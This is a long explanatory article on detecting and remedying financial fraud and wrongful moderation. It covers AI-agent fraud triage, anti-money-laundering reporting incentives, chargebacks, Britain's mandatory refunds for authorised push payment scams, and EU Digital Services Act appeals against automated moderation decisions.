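Software can now do much of an analyst's work on an alert. In *FIA Framework*, Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) tested this on card fraud with AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. One agent decides what to look into, another writes code to search the transaction records and draw charts, and a third interprets the charts. If a purchase took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home, for example, the agents may map the past week's purchases to see whether the cardholder was travelling. They repeat these steps until more evidence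 seems unlikely to change their assessment, and then write a report for the analyst.

The researchers also had a model judge each case from the report alone. It achieved an F1 score of 98 to 99 percent. F1 combines precision (P) with the share of frauds caught (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

When the agents investigated the 1,500 cases where an ordinary fraud model's predictions were least certain, the model's overall F1 rose by almost 9 percent on each of two datasets.

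An F1 score is a poor guide to how well such a system would work at a bank unless the share of bad cases is similar. On a test where half the cases are fraudulent, a program that catches 99 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest payments has an F1 of 99 percent. On the million transactions in the earlier example, the same program would have an F1 of 2 percent.

The program would be much more useful as a second filter on the 10,089 alerts. It would forward 89 real cases and about 100 false ones, so analysts would have about 189 alerts to read, nearly half of them real. This estimate is probably too optimistic for money laundering, because it assumes that the program's mistakes are unrelated to the first system's. The program may well flag many of the same legitimate payments that the first system wrongly flagged. It is also harder to train a program to detect money laundering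 than card fraud, because cardholders eventually report most thefts.

The software would close about 9,900 alerts, and the bank would not know how many of them involved actual laundering. If 20 did instead of one, a random check of 500 would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one, though the analysts would still have to recognise it. But no triage program could have helped with TD's main problem, because most of its transactions never went through a system that could produce alerts.

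### Too many reports or too few

Banks have long complained that the rules push them to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) of little use, because missing a SAR is risky and filing an unnecessary one is not. In TD's case, FinCEN could impose a penalty for each wilful failure to report of up to $69,733 or the amount of the transaction (capped at $278,937), whichever was greater. If a SAR takes $200 of staff time, filing it is cheaper once the chance of a $69,733 penalty exceeds about 0.3 percent. An honest misjudgment should not count as wilful, but the civil standard includes reckless disregard, and a cautious analyst who is unsure where that begins may file to be safe.

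TD reported too little, but that doesn't refute this complaint. The risk of a penalty encourages an analyst to report any suspicious case they see, while the cost of reviewing alerts encourages managers to limit how many cases reach analysts. A bank can therefore send the authorities too many weak reports about the customers it examines and none about the rest.

The US Treasury has accepted part of the industry's argument. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed rules that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. FinCEN acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. A bank would comply if it kept its programme up to date with its risks and carried it out "in all material respects". The final rules would take effect 12 months after FinCEN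 issues them (K2 Integrity, *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*, 2026). They were still a proposal in late October 2026, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reported a debate over whether they would make supervision smarter or weaker. In November, FinCEN made a separate proposal on the checks that banks make on their customers, and the FDIC (2026), another bank regulator, welcomed it.

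Concentrating on higher risks makes sense if the bank knows where they are. TD told a regulator that it had not monitored domestic ACH payments because it had always rated them as low-risk, but it later could not find any document supporting that rating. Under more flexible rules, supervisors would need to ask for evidence about the transactions a bank leaves out, and a random sample could provide some. By the formula for clean audits, it takes 29,956 checks that find no laundering to show that fewer than one transaction in 10,000 involves it. TD's 2018 backlog held more than twice that many alerts. But an analyst often can't recognise laundering from one payment, so the bank would have to sample whole accounts, and each check would take longer.

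## Reversing a payment, or paying for it afterwards

Reporting a suspicious payment to the authorities does not return the money. Victims of theft have to rely on other rules, which vary with how they paid. A bank can reverse a card payment months later, but an instant transfer is final within seconds.

### How a chargeback works

Suppose a woman finds a £158 charge on her card statement for headphones that she never ordered. A chargeback returns the money in these steps:

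1. She disputes the payment with the bank that issued her card. Under Visa's and Mastercard's rules, the bank can generally file a chargeback up to 120 days after the payment or, if goods never arrived, after the expected delivery date.
2. The bank credits her account while it looks into the dispute. British and EU law require banks to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless they suspect the customer of fraud.
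3. The bank sends the chargeback through the card network to the shop's bank, with a code for the reason. The shop's bank pays, then takes the money from the shop, usually with a fee on top.
4. The shop accepts the loss or contests it with evidence, such as a delivery record or proof that the order came from the woman's own phone.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. If the shop wins, the woman's bank may take the credit back.

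Who bears the loss depends largely on how the shop checked the buyer. If a thief orders online with only a card number, the shop usually pays. If the shop asked the cardholder's bank to confirm the buyer's identity, for example with a one-time passcode, the bank usually pays.

Some cardholders abuse this right by denying purchases they made and received, which the industry calls "friendly fraud". Contesting these disputes is often not worth the money. If a shop spends £20 of staff time on each contest and wins one in three, it loses money on average by contesting anything under £60. A false dispute also enters the bank's records as a confirmed fraud, which corrupts the labels used to train fraud models.

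Visa made such disputes easier to contest in 2023. A shop can now defeat a claim of fraud by showing two earlier, undisputed payments on the same card that match the disputed one in certain details, such as the device. The earlier payments must be at least 120 days old. By then the usual time for disputing them has run out, so the fact that the cardholder didn't dispute them counts as evidence.

### Why a fast and fallible approval is good enough

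The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, puts card fraud in 2025 at £594.9 million, across 3.78 million cases. Banks' checks stopped another £1.33 billion, so they missed about 31 percent of attempted fraud by value. Yet the losses came to only about 5.7p for every £100 spent on cards.

The right to a refund turns a large loss for a few people into a small cost for everyone. The average case cost £158, which would hurt many households, but banks refund almost all victims, and banks and shops recover the money through their fees and prices. The right also puts most of the losses on the banks and shops that decide how strict the checks should be. Without it, a careful customer would have to investigate every unfamiliar shop before paying, and a bank that approves payments in a quarter of a second would be risking other people's money.

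A chargeback does not always undo the wrong. If a shop took the money and sent nothing, the chargeback takes the money back from the shop. If a thief used the card, the chargeback repays the cardholder, but the thief still has the goods, and the shop or the bank bears the loss.

### Final within seconds

With a card, the shop requests the money from the customer's bank, while with a transfer, the customer instructs the bank to send it. Britain's Faster Payments system moves money between accounts almost immediately, and the EU requires instant transfers in euros to arrive within ten seconds. Once the money arrives, the payer can't revoke the payment. This is called payment finality, and it is useful to honest people. For example, someone selling a used car can hand over the keys as soon as the money arrives, without worrying that the buyer will dispute the payment next month.

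Fast payment is just as useful to thieves. They have the money sent to a "mule", a person or account that receives and passes on stolen funds, often for somebody else. Suppose a victim sends £8,000 to a mule at two o'clock. Within minutes the mule sends £2,000 to each of four other accounts, whose owners withdraw cash or buy cryptocurrency. When the victim calls their bank at five, it can ask the mule's bank to freeze and return whatever is left, but the mule's account is empty. The mule's bank would have to trace the money through the four other accounts, which may be at four other banks.

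Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned, found that victims' banks recovered 16 percent of the money in claims that qualified for a refund under the British scheme described below. They recovered at least some of the money in 28 percent of those claims. Larger firms tended to do better than smaller ones.

Banks can do more about the payments a victim has not yet made. In romance scams, where a fraudster pretends to be in love with the victim, victims make an average of 9.7 payments, according to UK Finance. The early payments are usually smaller, so a bank that recognised the scam after the second payment could prevent most of the loss even if it recovered none of the money already sent.

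### When the victim sends the money

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending money. UK Finance recorded 248,070 cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million. The average loss per case was about £2,300, nearly 15 times the average for card fraud.

Sometimes the victim means to pay a real person or firm and the fraudster diverts the payment, for instance by emailing a house buyer new account details in the name of their solicitor. In other cases the victim pays the account they meant to pay, but the seller has no car to sell or the investment fund does not exist. Diverted payments made up more than half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025.

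These frauds are hard to detect because the real customer logs in, passes every security check and may insist on paying when the bank calls. Because the customer consented, the refund rules for unauthorised payments also did not cover the loss. Many British banks signed a voluntary code on refunds before 2024, but its results were uneven. In 2023 its members returned 68 percent of the money their customers lost to APP scams. Other firms returned 17 percent, excluding TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee.

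### Britain's mandatory refunds

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP fraud:

| Rule | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals, very small businesses and eligible charities |
| Which payments | Those between UK accounts through Faster Payments or CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments |
| Time to claim | 13 months from the payment |
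| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim |
| Excess | Up to £100, if the victim's firm chooses to deduct it |
| Deadline for the refund | Five business days, with some exceptions |
| Who pays | The sending and receiving firms, half each |

Firms can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning or failing to report the scam promptly. They can't use this exception, or deduct the excess, if the victim was vulnerable in a way that made it materially harder to resist the scam. The scheme doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, unlawful purchases or ordinary disputes with a seller about quality or delivery. It also excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless somebody else controlled the second account.

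Suppose a fraudster tricks a man into sending £10,000. His bank deducts the £100 excess and refunds £9,900 within the week, then collects £4,950 from the firm that received the money. If the firms recover and keep 16 percent of the stolen money, they get back £1,600. The victim has then lost £100, the two firms have lost £8,300 between them, and the criminals have gained £8,400.

Only £1,600 of that refund reverses the theft. The rest is compensation, which moves the loss from the victim to the firms. The difference hardly matters to the victim, at least financially, but it matters to everyone else because the criminals still have £8,400 to spend on the next fraud. Critics of the scheme call it an "expensive refund mechanism", according to Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026).

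Their criticism leaves out how refunds change the firms' incentives. If the customer bears the whole loss, a bank has no financial reason to stop a transfer. If the bank has to pay half of a £1,000 fraud and a wrongful stop costs it £5, the formula used for declining card payments implies that it should stop the transfer once the probability of fraud exceeds about 1 percent. The receiving firm, which seldom paid anything before, now has the same reason to look for mules among its customers.

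### How much victims get back

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the rules for Faster Payments, reports that firms returned £316 million in the scheme's first 18 months, up to March 2026. This was 88 percent of the money lost in qualifying claims. Firms closed 82 percent of claims within five business days and 98 percent within 35.

The 88 percent describes only the claims that firms accepted as refundable. Consumers made about 438,300 claims, and firms decided that nearly a third of them did not qualify. The share returned is lower when the total includes more of the fraud:

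| What counts as a loss | Period | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that qualified under the scheme | October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% |
| Confirmed APP scams through Faster Payments | Before the scheme | 54% |
| Confirmed APP scams through Faster Payments | After it began | 65% |
| All APP fraud, including business and international payments | 2025 | 61% |

The first figure comes from the regulator, the next two from Frontier Economics and the last from UK Finance's totals. The rise from 54 to 65 percent is the most useful for judging whether the scheme helped victims, because Frontier calculated it in a comparable way before and after. The rise is worth about £39 million a year to victims, but firms pay that money, so society as a whole gains nothing from it directly.

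A victim's chances of getting their money back still depend on the bank. After the scheme began, firms returned between 21 and 94 percent of their customers' losses, although differences in record-keeping explain part of the gap. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others refused none for that reason. Firms also judged between 2 and 38 percent of claimants to be vulnerable, a range too wide to reflect only differences between their customers.

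Reimbursement also varies with the type of scam. In 2025, victims of fraudsters posing as the police or bank staff got back 80 percent of their losses, while victims of investment scams got back 48 percent. Investment scams accounted for the largest share of APP losses, 38 percent, and also take the longest to come to light. Refundee, a company that represents victims, told Frontier that its clients took an average of 18 months to report them, based on 594 cases. Victims who hire such a company may not be typical, but if the delay is anywhere near that long, many will discover the fraud only after the 13-month limit for claims has passed. Frontier could not measure this because its data covered only the scheme's first year.

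### Whether there is less fraud

Frontier found that losses to APP scams through Faster Payments were 21 percent lower after the scheme began than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance found that APP losses rose by 19 percent in 2025. Both findings can be right, because Frontier dates a scam to when the victim pays and UK Finance dates it to when the bank closes the claim. If someone paid into a fake fund in 2023 and discovered the fraud in 2025, Frontier would count the loss in 2023, before the scheme began, and UK Finance would count it in 2025.

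Frontier's method suits the question better, since a rule that began in October 2024 could not have prevented a payment in 2023. But when Frontier collected its data in December 2025, many recent victims had not yet noticed their losses. To compare scams of the same age, Frontier counted only those that victims reported within six months. Before the scheme, these made up 80 percent of reported losses. The other 20 percent came from scams that victims reported later, and Frontier cannot tell whether these have fallen. UK Finance (2026) objected that the method therefore undercounts investment and romance fraud, which are growing according to UK Finance's own figures.

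Frontier's data also end in September 2025, and the improvement may not have lasted. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports that APP losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, up 22 percent on a year earlier. Much of that may again be old investment fraud. But The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) reports that losses to purchase scams, where people pay for goods that never arrive, also rose, by 24 percent. Old frauds are unlikely to explain that increase, because buyers usually notice within weeks.

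It is also hard to tell how much of the fall was due to refunds. The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and looked instead at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent. This pattern is consistent with the prospect of paying refunds making firms act, since the worst firms had the most to lose, but firms also tend to move back towards the average after an unusually bad year.

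The firms' accounts to Frontier support the link. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code said its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls because of the refunds it would owe. It built new models to spot fraud, began to hold risky payments for checks and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Banks that already refunded their customers said the rules sped up work they would have done anyway.

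Some of the fraud has probably moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover. Losses from international APP scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since well before the scheme began.

Displacement to international scams could cancel the scheme's benefits. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which reduces the benefit from the £73 million fall to between £17 million and £29 million. The benefit would be £18 million higher if the slower scams fell as much as the others, and £39 million lower if the scheme caused the whole rise in international scams. With both adjustments, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the net benefit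 is probably positive, because fraud would likely have grown without the scheme.

### Whether refunds make people careless

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else will pay for the consequences. Here, customers might stop checking whom they pay, or invent scams to claim refunds, as some cardholders do with chargebacks.

The Payment Systems Regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. It notes that firms rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care, and 2 percent in early 2026. This is weak evidence, because it shows how often firms use the exception for carelessness, not how careful their customers are. Firms told Frontier that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Firms rejected even fewer claims as invented, 0.2 percent, but that figure also includes only the cases a firm could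 prove. A few firms suspect that invented claims have increased.

More convincing evidence suggests that refunds have not made people careless. In a survey in January 2025, only 24 percent of consumers had heard of the scheme, and a refund can't make people careless if they don't know about it. The number of scam payments also fell, from about 39,600 a month before the scheme to 34,700 after it. It rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value purchase scams. Carelessness might show first in these scams, though Frontier found some evidence that fraudsters were splitting the same theft into more payments, which would also raise the count.

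Losses under the voluntary code also suggest that any carelessness caused by refunds mattered less than what the banks did. Average scam losses were almost four times lower on transactions that the code covered. If refunds made people much more careless, customers of the banks that refunded most should have lost more. Those banks may have had better fraud controls, so the comparison doesn't rule out a small effect.

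There are also reasons to expect the effect to stay small. A victim may lose the £100 excess and anything above £85,000, has to admit to having been fooled, and can't be sure of a refund while the payment is going through. In the regulator's survey, 85 percent of victims described long-term effects on their lives, which a refund does not remove. But awareness of the scheme will probably grow, so the survey from its fourth month can't establish how people will behave in later years.

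### Two other approaches

Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that in June 2026 the UK was still the only country to require such refunds. The EU has relied more on prevention. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the customer of a mismatch before the money leaves. A bank that fails to do this must refund any payment that is misdirected as a result. Britain's largest banks have made the same check since 2020, which may help explain why diverted payments have become a smaller part of the problem. The check doesn't help when the victim knows the account holder's name and believes that person's story, as in most British APP losses today.

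The new EU payment rules that Parliament and member states agreed in November 2025 go further. Banks must refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the bank and the police. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up can owe the banks money. In Britain, scams by people posing as bank staff or police officers caused about 10 percent of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2025, so a refund rule limited to fake bank staff would have covered at most about a tenth of the money. Making platforms liable addresses a frequent complaint from British banks, which alone pay for APP fraud even though two-thirds of cases there begin online.

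Brazil tries to recover the stolen money. Its central bank runs Pix, an instant payment system that most of the population uses, and in 2021 added a special return mechanism for fraud. The victim has 80 days to complain to their own bank, and the receiving bank then freezes any money it finds in the fraudster's account. The banks have up to seven days to assess the case, and return the money if they agree that it was fraud. The mechanism originally reached only the first account, so fraudsters could defeat it by moving the money on immediately. Since February 2026, banks have had to trace the money into later accounts as well.

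Brazil's mechanism is a true reversal because any money the victim gets back comes from the fraudster, but the victim gets nothing if the accounts are empty. At Britain's recovery rate, a scheme that returned only recovered money would give victims 16p in the pound. Better tracing would still be worth having alongside mandatory refunds, since every pound firms recover from criminals reduces what the firms themselves have to pay.

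## Appeals against automated content moderation

A platform that wrongly removes a post can reverse its decision more easily than a bank can recover a stolen payment, because the platform usually still has the post and restoring it takes nothing from anyone else. But somebody first has to notice the mistake and persuade the platform to correct it, preferably before people lose interest in the post.

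The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users several ways to appeal content moderation decisions. It covers decisions to remove a post, show it to fewer people, stop a user from earning money on the platform or suspend an account. The act has applied to the largest platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) since 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Platforms that break it can be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

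### From removal to outside review

Suppose a platform's software mistakes a cook's video about sharpening knives for an advertisement for weapons and removes it. The case can then go through these steps:

1. The platform sends the cook a statement of reasons (Article 17). According to Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, it must give the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule that the video broke and the ways to contest the decision. It must also disclose whether software found the video or decided to remove it.
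2. The platform sends a copy without personal data to a public database run by the European Commission (Article 24(5)).
3. The cook can complain to the platform (Article 20). Software may help with the complaint, but the platform can't decide it by automated means alone.
4. If the platform stands by the removal, the cook can go to an independent out-of-court body certified by a national regulator (Article 21). The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases, according to Prompt Media's *Cum te poți apăra, fără să mergi în instanță* (2026). The platform must engage with it in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

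People who report a harmful post can use both kinds of appeal if the platform leaves it up.

The rule on complaints requires human involvement only when a user complains. It does not specify how closely the person must examine the case, so automation bias can affect the handling of complaints too.

### Billions of decisions, millions of complaints

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the previous six months, or about 21 million decisions a day (245 a second). The 367 platforms that submitted them labelled 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated. Many statements do not concern speech. In a ten-day sample from November 2023, Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping had submitted 52 percent of the statements.

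The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that by February 2026 users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which had reversed 30 percent of them. Far fewer disputes reach outside bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

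*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post by Maynard, adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes. If an employee spent two minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints, the work would take about 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day for the six months. Human review is therefore much more practical for complaints than for all decisions.

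### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-reported error rate for platforms. But it can differ greatly from the actual error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those the platform restricts.

Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts. On Platform A, 2 percent of the removals are mistakes. Of the users whose posts were removed by mistake, 20 percent appeal, as do 0.5 percent of the others. On Platform B, 10 percent of the removals are mistakes, but the appeal form is hard to find and gives users no room to explain. Only 5 percent of the users whose posts were removed by mistake appeal, along with 3 percent of the others, who have little to lose by trying.

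| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 4,900 | 27,000 |
| Reversal rate, if reviewers decide every appeal correctly | 45% | 16% |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes, but its reversal rate is about a third of Platform A's. If e is the error rate, a the share of wrongly treated users who appeal and b the share of correctly treated users who appeal, the reversal rate is

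ea ÷ (ea + (1 − e)b)

A regulator who knows only the reversal rate can't work out e. The platform also influences a and b through how it designs its appeals process.

The actual reversal rates vary widely:

| Service | Complaints reversed, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|
| SHEIN | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 9.6% |

Reversal rates depend on more than software quality, so these figures don't show that SHEIN's software is ten times worse than YouTube's. A seller may win an appeal by supplying a missing safety document, even if the marketplace was right to remove the listing without it. A platform can also lower its reversal rate by reviewing complaints less carefully.

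Reversals can give a rough minimum for the error rate. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in those six months. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that TikTok made 258.7 million decisions in the same period to enforce its own rules without a user's report. If all the reversals were right and concerned such decisions, TikTok was wrong at least 2.8 percent of the time. The true rate could be much higher, because this counts only mistakes that somebody appealed successfully.

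TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated removals were correct, which implies an error rate of 2.4 percent, slightly below that minimum. TikTok may have overestimated its accuracy, or some reversals may have concerned other decisions, such as leaving posts up. In either case, the error rate among automated removals could be far below the 46.2 percent reversal rate among complaints.

Most restrictions never lead to a complaint. The largest platforms received about 63 million complaints in the second half of 2025, while all platforms issued 3.8 billion statements in the later six-month period. If the two periods were similar, users complained about fewer than 2 in 100 decisions. Some users accept that they broke a rule, while others don't notice the restriction, doubt that a complaint will help or don't think the post is worth the trouble.

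Platforms can also discourage people from appealing. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that users of Meta's Facebook and Instagram could not explain their appeals or provide evidence. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. This should help reviewers, but it will also make Meta's reversal rates before and after the change hard to compare.

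The DSA lets platforms act against people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for this in the second half of 2025, over 90 percent of the total in Maynard's data. These suspensions save reviewers time, but they may discourage users with good cases.

Appeals by people whose posts were removed cannot reveal harmful content that the platform wrongly left up. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had a recall of 52 percent, meaning it caught about half the content it should have, and an accuracy that rounded to 100 percent. These figures can both be true if violations are rare. Suppose 100 of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 52 of them plus two posts that don't. It has missed nearly half the violations but made the right decision on 99.995 percent of all posts.

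YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 percent for users' content and 99.96 percent for advertisements. The first figure is so low that YouTube probably measured something different from the other platforms.

A platform could measure its errors much better by having people review random samples of the posts it removed and the posts it left up. Selective labels are less of a problem here than in card fraud, because a reviewer can still examine a removed post.

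### When the platform withholds the evidence

An outside body can judge a removal only if it can see what the platform removed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* shows how often that content is unavailable. The Centre, an out-of-court body in Ireland, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. From April 2025 to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible.

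For each eligible case, the Centre asks the platform for the content. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it can make a "default decision" in the user's favour. For a post that is still online, it may instead use the link the user supplied. It made 7,378 default decisions, 72 percent of its total.

| Dispute | Decided after seeing the content | Decided by default | Platform overturned after the Centre saw the content |
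|---|---|---|---|
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | About 1,200 | 52% |
| Post left up | More than 2,100 | About 1,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | About 5,000 | 35% |

The last number of default decisions is the total minus the other two numbers, so it includes a few cases about pages and groups.

The Centre overturned 88 percent of the decisions it dealt with if default decisions count as defeats for the platforms, and 59 percent if they don't. Maynard's figure for all outside bodies, 85.5 percent of 7,770 disputes, probably includes many default decisions too, so it isn't a reliable measure of how often platforms were wrong.

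Even the 59 percent figure depends on which cases were submitted. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts left up came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or for diversity in the media. The Centre sided with them 68 percent of the time. This is good evidence that platforms leave up many posts that break their own rules, but it doesn't show how common such posts are.

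Suspended users are in the worst position. For each suspension, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. According to the Centre, platforms sometimes claim they can't find the post, and sometimes send only the text of the user's profile. Some of these cases may have an innocent explanation, since most of the suspensions concerned rules about accounts, and such a suspension may rest on a pattern of behaviour rather than one post. But the platform must have had some evidence when it acted, and it could save that evidence with the decision.

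A default decision from an out-of-court body is much weaker than a default judgment from a court, which a company must obey even if it ignored the lawsuit. A platform that ignores the Centre's request can also ignore the resulting decision and leave the account suspended. The user also does not learn whether the suspension was justified.

Winning after a full review does not guarantee a remedy either. The Centre told platforms about more than 1,000 decisions in the campaign groups' cases but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Individual users have sometimes done better. A Czech photographer whose nude photograph followed Facebook's rules complained to the Centre in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

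Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, counts wrongful account suspensions among the problems that Meta's new commitments don't solve. Suspended users can explain their case to Meta in a text box, but this doesn't give an outside body the evidence.

### Who pays for a second opinion

Eleven certified bodies now hear these disputes. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) report in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all are free to users and that the platforms pay whether they win or lose. They argue that this rewards quantity over quality. They draw on the experience of a working group of platforms, which have an interest in lower fees, but their account of how the system changed is still worth considering.

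The idea owed much to a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and the chance of an outside appeal made the moderators' decisions more accurate. The outside decision was binding, and the person complaining paid a significant fee. The platform refunded the fee and the cost of the dispute only if the complaint succeeded.

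The final law made the decisions non-binding because critics feared that binding ones would privatise the courts. It allowed only a small fee for users, and competition then eliminated even that, because users can choose which body hears their case and tend to choose a free one. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee but never charged it, and Hungary's regulator abolished the fee for its own body in March 2026. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Europe's current system.

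A fee refunded after a successful appeal would discourage weak appeals. If a restored post is worth €20 to its owner and losing costs €10, appealing is worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeds one in three. But someone who values the post at €5 would need a chance above two in three. Many moderation errors do small harm to many people, so a fee could deter valid appeals as well as weak ones. Charging platforms more when they lose or withhold evidence would give them a reason to cooperate without discouraging users.

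The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published in November 2026, found the dispute settlement system "operational and developing". It examines five problems: which decisions the dispute settlement bodies may review, how platforms share information, whether platforms tell users about the bodies, who pays, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' rulings.

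### What the public database can and cannot reveal

The public database includes decisions that nobody appealed, but outsiders cannot check whether they were correct because its entries contain neither the post nor a link to it. An auditor can see that a platform removed a video for breaking its rules on violence, but not whether the video was violent.

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, studied 439 million statements from late 2023 and early 2024. None of the eight platforms in their sample gave the language of the content, so the researchers could not test whether automated moderation worked worse in some languages. Kaushal and colleagues found that the form that platforms fill in has no field for the user's options to contest the decision, although the law requires the statement to include them.

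Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, the first that had to follow a common template. For decisions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules, the two sources should match:

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
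| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Error estimates can vary considerably by source. Dividing TikTok's 7.1 million reversals by the number of decisions in the database gives a minimum error rate of 4.2 percent rather than 2.8 percent.

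Some entries also reach the database too late to warn an auditor of a sudden jump in removals. TikTok's typical delay between a decision and its submission was 17.6 days, and X's was 30.9 days. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period.

The label "fully automated" is unreliable too. Facebook and Instagram applied it to none of their statements, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual but reported that they took effect on the day users posted the content, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The 43 percent on the database's front page therefore reflects how platforms label their decisions, and the true share of fully automated decisions may be higher.

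The database still helps researchers find contradictions. They needed it to compare X's claims about manual moderation with its reports of automated tools. It can also show which platforms act slowly or suddenly change their practices. But researchers must see the posts themselves to judge whether the decisions were right. The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but they have met substantial obstacles in using that right.

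### How delay erodes the remedy

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case. Whether that is too slow depends on how quickly people lose interest in the content.

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models the spread of harmful posts as a "self-exciting" process, in which each post makes further posts more likely. If a post leads directly to n others on average, and each of those leads to n more, the expected total of further posts is n + n² + n³ and so on, or n ÷ (1 − n) when n is below 1. Raising n from 0.5 to 0.9 raises this total from one to nine, so a small rise in n can do a lot of harm.

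They call the number of these "offspring" the post's potential harm. Its half-life is the time it takes for half of them to appear. In a simplified version where the spread keeps halving at the same pace, removing a post after time t prevents this share of its offspring:

2^(−t ÷ half-life)

| Half-life | Prevented by removal after 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 65 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | Almost none | Almost none |
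| 6 hours | 89% | 6% | Almost none |
| 24 hours | 97% | 50% | Almost none |
| 7 days | 99.6% | 91% | 0.2% |

Schneider and Rizoiu found that removal within 24 hours can still reduce harm on fast-moving platforms such as X, especially for the most harmful posts. The table suggests this is because even late removal can prevent many posts. With a half-life of six hours, removal after a day prevents only about 6 percent of the offspring, but that is 625 posts if the original would have led to 10,000. After 65 days, removal prevents almost nothing unless the post reaches a new audience.

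Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, reached a similar conclusion with a simulation based on the DSA database. Removal within hours greatly reduced people's exposure to illegal content, and longer delays weakened the effect. They also warn that strict deadlines don't shorten the time it takes to find the content and can make moderators' decisions worse.

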